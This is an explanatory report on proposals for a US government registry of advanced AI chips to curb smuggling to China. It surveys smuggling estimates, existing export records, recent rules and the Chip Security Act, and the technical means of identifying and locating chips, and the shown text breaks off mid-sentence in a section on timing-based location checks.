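# A National Registry of AI Chips for Export Enforcement

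## What is an AI chip registry, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An AI chip registry is a proposed database that would track each advanced AI chip from its first sale to its disposal, recording where it is, who owns it and who uses it. Under most of the detailed proposals, the registry would be run by the US government, which has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China since 2022 and has had trouble tracing chips after dealers resell them. The registry's main purpose would be to expose smuggling. For example, it should help investigators detect that a chip recorded as being in a Malaysian data centre is actually running in Shenzhen.

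### AI chips and the limits on selling them

An AI chip is a high-performance processor used in data centres to train or run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term for high-end data-centre hardware, which excludes the processors in phones, cars and game consoles. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first built to draw images and later found well suited to neural networks. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its A100, its H100 of 2023 and its later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, account for nearly all the chips in the smuggling cases. Buyers seldom handle individual chips, because they usually come installed in larger systems. A typical server holds eight, and Nvidia's largest systems put 72 into a rack that weighs nearly two tons.

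Export controls are legal limits on sending listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips, decides on licences and investigates violations. The rules identify chips by technical performance, under two classification codes. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives these as 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers that contain them. US law applies to controlled goods abroad, so a Malaysian dealer who forwards a controlled server to China without a licence breaks it even if the server was never in the United States. Most of these servers never enter the country, because factories in Taiwan make the chips.

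The controls have changed several times. BIS imposed the first broad limits in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to cover two reduced-performance chips that Nvidia had sold to Chinese customers. In April 2025 it required licences for another such chip, the H20, but it relented in July. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses a further loosening, the decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. An advanced Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer proof of a crime. An investigator has to know which chip it is and whether a licence covered its shipment there.

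Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its authorisation does not allow. Renting access to a chip usually isn't diversion. A Chinese company that uses chips in Singapore over a network, without possessing them, generally breaks no US rule if it respects certain end-use restrictions and is not under sanctions.

BIS has limited resources to enforce these controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts BIS's export-enforcement budget at about $55 million in 2024 and reports that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit what the agency can investigate inside China. BIS therefore relies on exporters to screen their own buyers, but exporters have little legal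 incentive to do so thoroughly. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to use its power to fine companies for violations they did not know about.

### The route from designer to end user

Nvidia designs its chips, contracts out their manufacture and typically sells them to companies such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into servers. The server makers sell to end users, the organisations that operate the machines, such as AI laboratories, cloud companies and universities. These sales often go through distributors and resellers, sometimes through several of them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling.

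Nvidia usually helps negotiate large orders, so it knows something about those buyers. When a small order passes through two or three dealers, it may never learn the end user's name. Its accounts are also a poor guide to where its chips go. Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia booked 18 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers billed in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there. Companies use Singapore as an invoicing centre, so the 18 percent is a weaker sign that many of those chips were bound for China than Grunewald and Fist took it to be, but neither figure shows where the chips ended up.

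The news site The Information reconstructed one such case, which Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The chips sat there for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, and then went on to China.

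That chain has several weak points. A dealer can sell to a shell company whose owners it has not traced. A real cloud company can buy far more servers than it plans to keep and forward the rest. Shipments can be relabelled in transit, and Chinese sellers told reporters of some relabelled as tea or toys. The rented data centre is the most instructive example, because an inspector who visited in the right week would have found every chip at the location listed in the paperwork.

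### Nvidia's change of position

For a long time Nvidia disputed that chip smuggling to China was a problem. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). He argued that Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily, giving the example of a two-ton rack, which Fortune also reported, and that its customers monitored themselves. The argument was weak even then, because smugglers move servers as ordinary freight, and sellers on Chinese websites were advertising eight-chip servers and single cards, which are much smaller than a rack.

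The position became harder to defend in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro with smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that two senators then asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia its China licences. Some months later, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to improve its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*.

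On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections suggested that the company did not want Nvidia looking at some of the boxes. His denial in May 2025 therefore came after he knew of the investigation and the month before Nvidia stopped the sales. Huang said he had not lied, because he had believed Megaspeed innocent, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national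 security* (Mollman, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Five days after the hearing, the Justice Department linked it to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

Huang also conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling." A government registry rests on more or less the same premise, although he did not ask for one. Nvidia and its critics no longer dispute that smuggling happens, but his testimony does not show how much of it there is.

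### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have used those cases to build statistical models.

Grunewald and Fist modelled how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, assuming two routes. In the first, many small vendors each sell a modest number of chips, so the total is the number of vendors multiplied by sales per vendor. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips and confirmed 25 of them; Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. With 70 vendors, that gives between about 14,000 and 840,000 chips a year, so most of the spread on this route comes from sales per vendor, which no one has measured well. In the second route, front companies posing as cloud providers buy in bulk and forward a share. The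 researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, and weighted the two routes by how probable they thought each was. Their median was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a later and larger estimate based on two calculations. The first starts with known allegations of chips leaving legitimate channels, discounts them for false or exaggerated reports, and scales them up for undetected schemes. The second starts with the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by their sales volumes, much as the CNAS model does. The first gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and the second about 700,000. The blended estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.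 An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so one B200 counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS model | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

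These figures come from Epoch AI's own comparison. ChinaTalk is a newsletter whose analyst extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. Tavenner cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 but doesn't identify its source. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 fits that description because it counts physical chips. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer to Tavenner's number, but it measures capacity rather than the number of chips.

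Estimates of chip smuggling span wide ranges, mostly because nobody knows how much goes undetected. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the true total is twice the known cases, and if nine-tenths does, it is ten times. Epoch AI's median guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no closer comparison. The known cases are also uncertain. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in a warehouse, or somewhere the inspectors did not go.

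The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total. An error in the CNAS numbers would therefore affect all three. Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap in servers is hard to dismiss.

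Smugglers seem to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is hard to say much more with confidence. None of the figures includes rented chips outside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. A registry that recorded only location would not identify which chips were being rented.

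### What a registry is, and what it is not

An AI chip registry, as described in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, would record each advanced chip's unique number and current owner. The entry would be updated whenever the chip changed hands, broke or went out of service. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The essay compares the proposal to existing registries of cars, company shares and fissile nuclear material. It considers a government agency the most plausible operator, but says an international body, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also run the registry.

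A registry holds what owners and dealers have reported about where each chip should be, and a smuggler can report falsely. Location verification is a separate step that checks those reports, for instance by sending an inspector, or by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places to limit how far away it can be. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats a central registry as a complement to such timing checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) makes the same distinction, recommending that a single entity be responsible both for knowing each chip's intended location and for verifying it, even after several changes of owner.

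An AI chip registry and location verification depend on each other. An investigator with only a registry can find contradictions between reports, such as a transfer that the seller declares but the buyer never confirms, but can't detect false reports that are consistent with each other. Location verification can show that a chip is in Johor, but not whether it should be there or who was last responsible for it. Verification also requires a list of the chips that should respond, which is already a simple registry, because otherwise no one will notice when a chip stops responding.

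IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checks on a chip's location, its user and its use, and a registry could hold a declaration for each. Licensing happens before delivery, as does a know-your-customer check, in which the seller asks who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the goods for. Both can supply a registry's first entry, but they don't track the chip afterwards.

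### Where the proposal came from

The idea of a chip registry has two origins, each with a different purpose. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, studied how a regulator could verify that companies obey rules on training powerful AI models. He proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of their computations for later inspection. This fails if a developer can train on chips the regulator doesn't know about, so the regulator needs a record of who holds them. The Asterisk essay, which builds on Shavit's framework, therefore starts with a registry, then proposes that owners of large numbers of chips register their training runs, probably with the same body.

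Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald came to the idea of a chip registry by studying smuggling. Their CNAS paper appeared in October 2023, a few months after the H100 reached the market, when known smuggling cases involved tens of chips at a time. They gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for 2024 is eleven times as high.

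Sastry and colleagues combined these two lines of work in February 2024. They describe a ledger of chip transfers that auditors could use to detect diversion and decide who is liable for it, and credit the idea to both Shavit (in one work) and Fist and Grunewald (in another). Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and factories and cloud companies could help document the chain of custody. Each chip might also carry a physical identifier added on the production line, though they leave open how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. They call the registry international but do not say who would run it. They present it as an option to examine, and warn about privacy and about how a corrupt or oppressive government might use the information.

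Cheng's 2024 report for the research group Convergence Analysis makes a more definite proposal, in which new legislation would direct BIS to register high-end chips at manufacture and collect reports of later transfers. Registration looks easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market between them and BIS would deal with only two or three companies. Collecting the transfer reports looks harder. Cheng found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and expected that doing so worldwide would require a drastic expansion of US jurisdiction and provoke allied governments. Cheng still predicts an immediate fall in smuggling, but no trial has tested that forecast, and it depends on the transfer reporting that Cheng considers hard.

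In 2025 Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version that BIS could introduce under its existing powers and budget. Anyone who initiated a change of ownership or location involving more than 100 controlled items and a foreign party or place would report it to BIS within a month, on a standard form, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. The threshold of 100 limits paperwork but leaves a large gap. If each item is an eight-chip server, 100 items contain 800 chips. The $120 million Malaysian order, for about 300 servers, would have been reportable, but many of the small vendors in Grunewald and Fist's own smuggling model, some of which sell 17 chips a month, would never have had to file a form. Members of Congress have since put more emphasis on verification, through the proposed Chip Security Act.

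## What do US authorities already record, and what would new law add?

The US government already collects a lot of information about AI chips, but nearly all of it describes a shipment at the time someone arranges it. Usually nobody has to update the information when the chips move again. An investigator looking for a particular server therefore has to start from an old form and trace the server from one company to the next.

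### What the government holds now

The licence application is usually the fullest description of a sale. An exporter who needs a licence fills in BIS's online form, which asks for the goods, their quantity and value, the buyer, any intermediaries, the end user and the intended use. BIS estimates that this takes 29.7 minutes (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). A licence generally lasts four years, and the exporter can ship the goods in batches or not at all, so BIS's record of what it permitted may differ from what arrived.

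Before controlled goods leave the United States, exporters also file an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System, a database used by the Census Bureau and US customs. The declaration gives the recipient, destination, classification code, quantity, value and licence number. It does not require a chip's serial number, although someone exporting a used car must enter its vehicle identification number. A bigger limitation is that the declaration covers only goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never appears in the database.

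The closest thing to a registry is the Data Center Validated End User scheme, which BIS opened in 2024 for data centres abroad. BIS vets an operator once, and suppliers can then ship chips to it without a licence for each order. In exchange, the operator keeps an inventory log, reports to BIS every six months and accepts inspections. These records describe chips after delivery, but they are self-reported, can be six months old and cover only companies that chose to join.

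Companies hold much of the rest. BIS's rules require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes those rules, lets the agency demand books, records and other information from anyone subject to the Act. BIS can use that power to ask a server maker which machines it sold to a given dealer, and then ask the dealer who bought them. But BIS has to know which company to ask, and from each answer it learns only the next company in the chain.

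This system could have recorded almost nothing about the $120 million order that a Malaysian shell company placed for a Chinese firm. At that time, Malaysian buyers needed a licence for H100s only if they had a Chinese parent company, and the shell company existed to hide such a parent. There was therefore no licence application, and if the servers came straight from Taiwan, there was no US export declaration either. BIS could have demanded the seller's records, but those would have shown only the rented data centre, from which the chips were soon moved.

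### The reporting duty that lapsed

For a time, the government planned to collect reports on the largest clusters of chips. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to clusters in a single data centre that had fast connections between machines and could perform 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision.

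In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The lapsed reporting duty would have done little against smuggling. It applied to clusters rather than individual chips, so a company could have reported its total honestly without identifying a single server. The threshold was also far too high to catch the Malaysian order, which was at most a twentieth of the size that would have triggered a report. The duty's purpose was to find out who could train the most powerful models, which is much closer to Shavit's original reason for a chip registry than to Grunewald and Fist's.

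### The November 2026 rule

BIS began to collect more information about overseas data centres in November 2026, when it published an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls by using chips remotely in third countries. BIS had previously concluded, in a 2009 advisory opinion that it reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

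The new rule partly restricts that freedom. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The test also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

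If a data centre bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, that change of use also requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS should therefore receive applications that describe how some chips are being used now, information it seldom gets from an ordinary export licence.

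The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to, and transfers within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary decided that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. An exclusion covers qualifying buyers with US headquarters or a US parent. A supplier that relies on it must report the transaction, which is the rule's main reporting duty.

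If everyone complied, BIS would hold either an application or a report for most new sales of these chips in the five countries, including resales between Malaysian dealers. That is much more than it had when the shell company placed its order, but it still falls short of a registry. Export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use, so a company that moves its own servers from one Malaysian city to another files nothing. Chips that reached Malaysia before November need no new paperwork until someone resells them or changes their use. And smugglers who would once have lied to Nvidia can now lie on a licence application, although prosecutors could then use the false statement against them.

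Some of the information the rule demands will stay in company files. Johnson quotes a passage that requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the embargoed countries. A separate rule on the affiliates of blacklisted firms is suspended until 10 January 2027.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. Enforcement would probably have given BIS records from many more countries than it now covers. The rules may change again, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

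### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a bill that would let the Commerce Department routinely track chips after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version in March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another revision, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

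Most of the bill concerns "chip security mechanisms", which are ways of checking that an exported chip has not been diverted. The powers to build a registry take up a few lines in a clause on enforcement.

| | US Senate bill, May 2025 | US House of Representatives amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify ownership and location of exported chips | Commerce may | Commerce may |
| Keep a record of each product's location and current end user | Commerce may | Commerce may |
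| Compel information for the record | From holders of a licence or other authorisation | From anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the product, or in its licensed transfer |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Check on exported chips | Location verification, within 180 days | Any approved mechanism that can detect diversion to a destination of concern, within one year |
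| Chips in the United States | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |

The wording of the first two powers did not change between May 2025 and June 2026. Both versions of the bill allow but do not require the Commerce Secretary to "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products", and neither provides money for it. BIS is short of staff and might well leave the power unused even if the bill takes effect.

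The bill gives few details of the database Commerce might build. The database would have to list each product's location and current end user but not its owner, although Commerce could verify ownership separately. It would not have to list earlier owners either, so an investigator might learn who has a server without learning which dealer supplied it. The texts set no schedule for updating entries and don't specify whether an entry covers one chip or a server of eight.

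The June amendment would greatly change whom Commerce can compel to provide information. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could demand it only from a person who had received a licence or other authorisation to move the chips. A dealer who bought second-hand servers in Malaysia, where no licence was then necessary, would have had no duty to answer under that clause. The amendment would cover that dealer through the words "sale" and "distribution". It would also cover Nvidia as the designer, and probably the operator of a rented data centre, since the list includes people responsible for a product's physical security. The list does not include ordinary buyers, so Commerce would have to seek information about many end users from their suppliers or landlords.

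The June wording lets Commerce question people about a product "being exported", but its power to verify covers one that "has been exported". A dealer's lawyer could argue that the duty to supply information does not cover chips that left the factory years ago. If that reading prevailed, the registry would start with new sales and grow slowly. Chips already smuggled, and the much larger number already sold lawfully, would enter it only if their owners resold them or Commerce found them by other means.

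BIS can already demand records from people subject to export controls, and Grunewald and Fist think it could require routine reports of chip transfers without a new statute. The June text would mainly remove doubt about that authority by specifying which companies must answer and what the information is for. This would make a worldwide reporting rule easier to defend in court, but it would not give BIS any more practical ability to compel an answer from a foreign dealer who ignores the request.

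### A check that does not fill the record

With each revision, the bill's mandatory requirements have become less suited to the record it makes optional. Cotton's version would have required every covered chip to have location verification before export, so Commerce would have received, or could easily have obtained, the information a registry needs most.

By March 2026 location verification had become one choice among several. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the committee's version would also accept periodic audits at the end user's site, and that Commerce would decide which method to require. The June amendment has the same approach and spells out four kinds of mechanism:

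- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic written assurances, from a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timing checks against trusted servers;
- anything else that Commerce finds can demonstrate with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other that the Commerce Secretary adds. The June text requires only determining whether a chip has gone to one. A timing check could rule out that a server is in China without identifying the building it is in, and a large American cloud company could state that all its chips are accounted for without listing them. Either would satisfy the mandatory part of the bill, but Commerce would still lack a location and an end user for each product. To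 fill the database, Commerce would also need to use its optional power to compel information.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, has a different concern: the text requires periodic audits, but these may be announced in advance. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive or bring them back in time. The Malaysian smugglers planned around a visit from Nvidia in much the same way. The criticism of the statute is fair, but Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

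The 2025 bill would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company could therefore wait for evidence of wrongdoing, and a careless one might never find any. The June text is weaker in that Commerce can choose whether to require reports, but it sets a much lower threshold for reporting. If Commerce did require reports, a company would have to file one whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, even if the chip had simply stopped responding.

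The June amendment also states that the bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The last exclusion spares American data centres paperwork but leaves a gap in the registry. A smuggler who buys servers from an American reseller and ships them abroad under a false description has not declared an export of AI chips, so the registry would have no entry showing that the description was false. The reseller would still have sales records, but BIS would have to seek them out.

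Commerce would get considerable freedom over timing and scope. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required effective mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them to the extent consistent with a report that Commerce itself would send to Congress within 210 days. Draft regulations would follow within 270 days and a final rule within a year. Commerce could also waive any requirement after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. The waiver would be fairly hard to use, since Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms both unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its existing powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme.

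The June text also omits the 2025 bill's requirement that Commerce study methods of verifying a chip's workload, meaning what it is computing. The June text's general wording would still leave Commerce free to study such methods.

### Whether the record survived in the defence bill

The Chip Security Act now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Defense Department policy and often includes other bills. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that there was a move in mid-July 2026 to add three China-related export measures to the defense act. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released the same text that day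 under the title *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

The defense authorization bill includes the Chip Security Act. The Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (2026) reports in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism to check for diversion. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Both reports suggest that the mandatory check survived the negotiations. Neither mentions a government record of locations and end users, or the power to compel information for one, so it remains unclear whether the registry clauses also survived. "Tracking" by businesses could involve much less than a database at the Commerce Department.

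Other parts of the bill would also create records. According to Busan Ilbo, companies from China and other countries of concern would need Commerce's permission for remote access to advanced chips above a certain scale, which would put something like the November rule into statute. Commerce would have to refuse licences to sell those companies the most capable chips, which would block Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. It would also have to send Congress the application and draft licence at least 15 days before approving an export of less powerful controlled chips. Members of Congress would then see individual sales to China before they happened, but not chips that go there without a licence.

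As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

### The CNAS alternative

Grunewald and Fist's proposal for CNAS would require companies to notify BIS of large transfers, so BIS's record would grow with ordinary trade. The Chip Security Act relies mostly on checks instead. Under the June amendment, Commerce could decline to keep a record, and any reports it required about failed checks would cover only the doubtful cases.

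The notice would also cover changes of location without a change of owner, including moves within one country, which the November rule does not cover. The notice's 100-item threshold is a weakness compared with the Chip Security Act, which would require a security mechanism for even a single exported server. The notice would add relatively little in the five countries where BIS now requires licences or reports for new sales, and would be more useful where large orders still go through without either.

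If the notice had been required when the Malaysian shell company bought its servers, the seller would have had to give BIS the buyer's name and the destination. The smugglers probably would not have reported the onward shipment, but BIS would have had an address to inspect and a new company to investigate, perhaps while the chips were still there. A one-month deadline is long, though, for chips that stayed only a few weeks. A shorter deadline would help, and BIS could set one without waiting for Congress. The June amendment would give Commerce up to a year to write its first rule.

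## How would the registry identify each chip and keep its location current?

The Chip Security Act would have the registry record each chip's location and end user, and would let Commerce decide what else to include. In its 2024 paper on location verification, IAPS suggests recording a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, the site or country where it is in use, and other relevant data. A manufacturer and its first customer could fill in most of those fields on the day of sale. Keeping them accurate for years is harder because it depends on later owners reporting what they do with the chip, and some of them will have reasons to lie.

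### One chip from factory to scrap

No published proposal covers every stage of a chip's life, but most would require whoever passes a chip on to report the transfer. Under that rule, the registry entry for an H100 that goes through a server maker and a reseller to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, might change as follows.

| Event | Who would report it | What would change in the entry |
|---|---|---|
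| Manufacture | Nvidia, as the designer | New entry with serial number, model and current holder |
| Assembly | Server maker | Server's serial number, linked to the chips inside; location |
| Sale | Each seller, with the buyer confirming | Owner, end user, licence number if any, intended location |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Declared location; status becomes "in service" |
| Repair or replacement | Operator and repairer | Old chip: server link removed, new location and status. New chip: linked to the server |
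| Resale | Owner, with the buyer confirming | Owner, end user, intended location |
| Destruction | Recycler or manufacturer | Status becomes "destroyed", with date and evidence |

The early stages of the supply chain involve few companies. Nvidia and a small number of server makers handle most new chips, and IAPS, in its 2026 guide to verification, counts only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. These distributors supply many more resellers, which are often small. IAPS considers it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail through the resellers. It suggests tracing a random sample instead, by comparing invoices with carriers' tracking data and warehouses' receiving reports, but considers even this a weak check because companies can forge documents. With a registry, investigators would have less to reconstruct because each company would report at the time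 of the sale, but the registry would still rely on the same small resellers to report.

Chips usually change hands already installed in servers, so the registry could link the entries for each server's chips and update them all from a single report. The operator would then have to report whenever it removes a chip, or the registry would still show that chip moving with the server.

Those reports would be fairly rare. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility, which found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would have to record about 4,500 replacements a year, or 12 a day. The estimate is based on only about five replacements a year, so it could be quite wrong for other data centres, but the paperwork would be manageable even if the true rate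 were several times higher.

Destruction is probably the easiest event to fake. An owner could declare a working chip dead and sell it to a smuggler, and nobody would expect the chip to pass later checks. This would be harder if owners had to send dead chips to the manufacturer or an approved recycler, which would then close the chip's registry entry. BIS could also compare failure rates. An operator that reported 5 percent of its chips dead each year, more than ten times the rate in the study, would warrant an inspection.

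### Serial numbers and secret keys

An inspector must be able to match a registry entry to a physical chip. The simplest way is to read the serial number on the chip or its server, which works even when the machine is switched off in a warehouse. But a matching number doesn't prove that the hardware is the registered item, because someone can move a label from one chip to another. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Super Micro case put serial-number stickers on dummy servers.

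Attestation is harder to fake. It is a digitally signed statement that a chip produces with a secret key stored inside it, to prove its identity or state. It could work with the registry as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip its secret key and enters a matching public key in the registry. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.
2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge.
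3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the registry.

The number is different each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. A valid signature shows that a device holding that chip's key was switched on and connected a moment ago, but not where the device is or who owns it. IAPS suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation, since attestation takes more time and requires a powered-on chip.

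Mobile networks already run a similar check on a far larger scale. Each phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network looks the number up in a register of stolen phones, as IAPS explains. The network can refuse to connect a stolen phone. An AI chip can run without anyone's permission, so a registry could list it as missing but not stop anyone from using it.

Attestation also depends on the key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then load the key onto an ordinary computer in Johor, which would give correct replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.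 A registry would have to distinguish millions of nearly identical chips and keep doing so as they aged, which is much harder.

### Declared and measured location

The registry would need two location fields for each chip. The declared location is the address that the owner or operator reports. The measured location is the result of a check, and should include a date, a method and a margin of error. For the Johor chip, the registry might list a particular building as the declared location since March and "within 200 km of Singapore" as the measured location on 1 December. If each new measurement overwrote the declaration, the registry would lose the contradictions between the two that investigators are looking for.

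BIS can't get declared locations from its current records. According to IAPS, its licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments rather than the chips at a site today. If a data centre had received 1,000 chips and lawfully resold 300, an inspector with only those records would think 300 were missing.

Even an imprecise location measurement can contradict a declaration, but it would not detect a chip's move from one building in Johor to another, perhaps to a different operator. The registry would depend on declarations and inspections to track such moves.

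### Timing a chip's replies

Ping-based location verification adds a clock to the attestation procedure. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, notes the time when it sends the challenge and again when the signed reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

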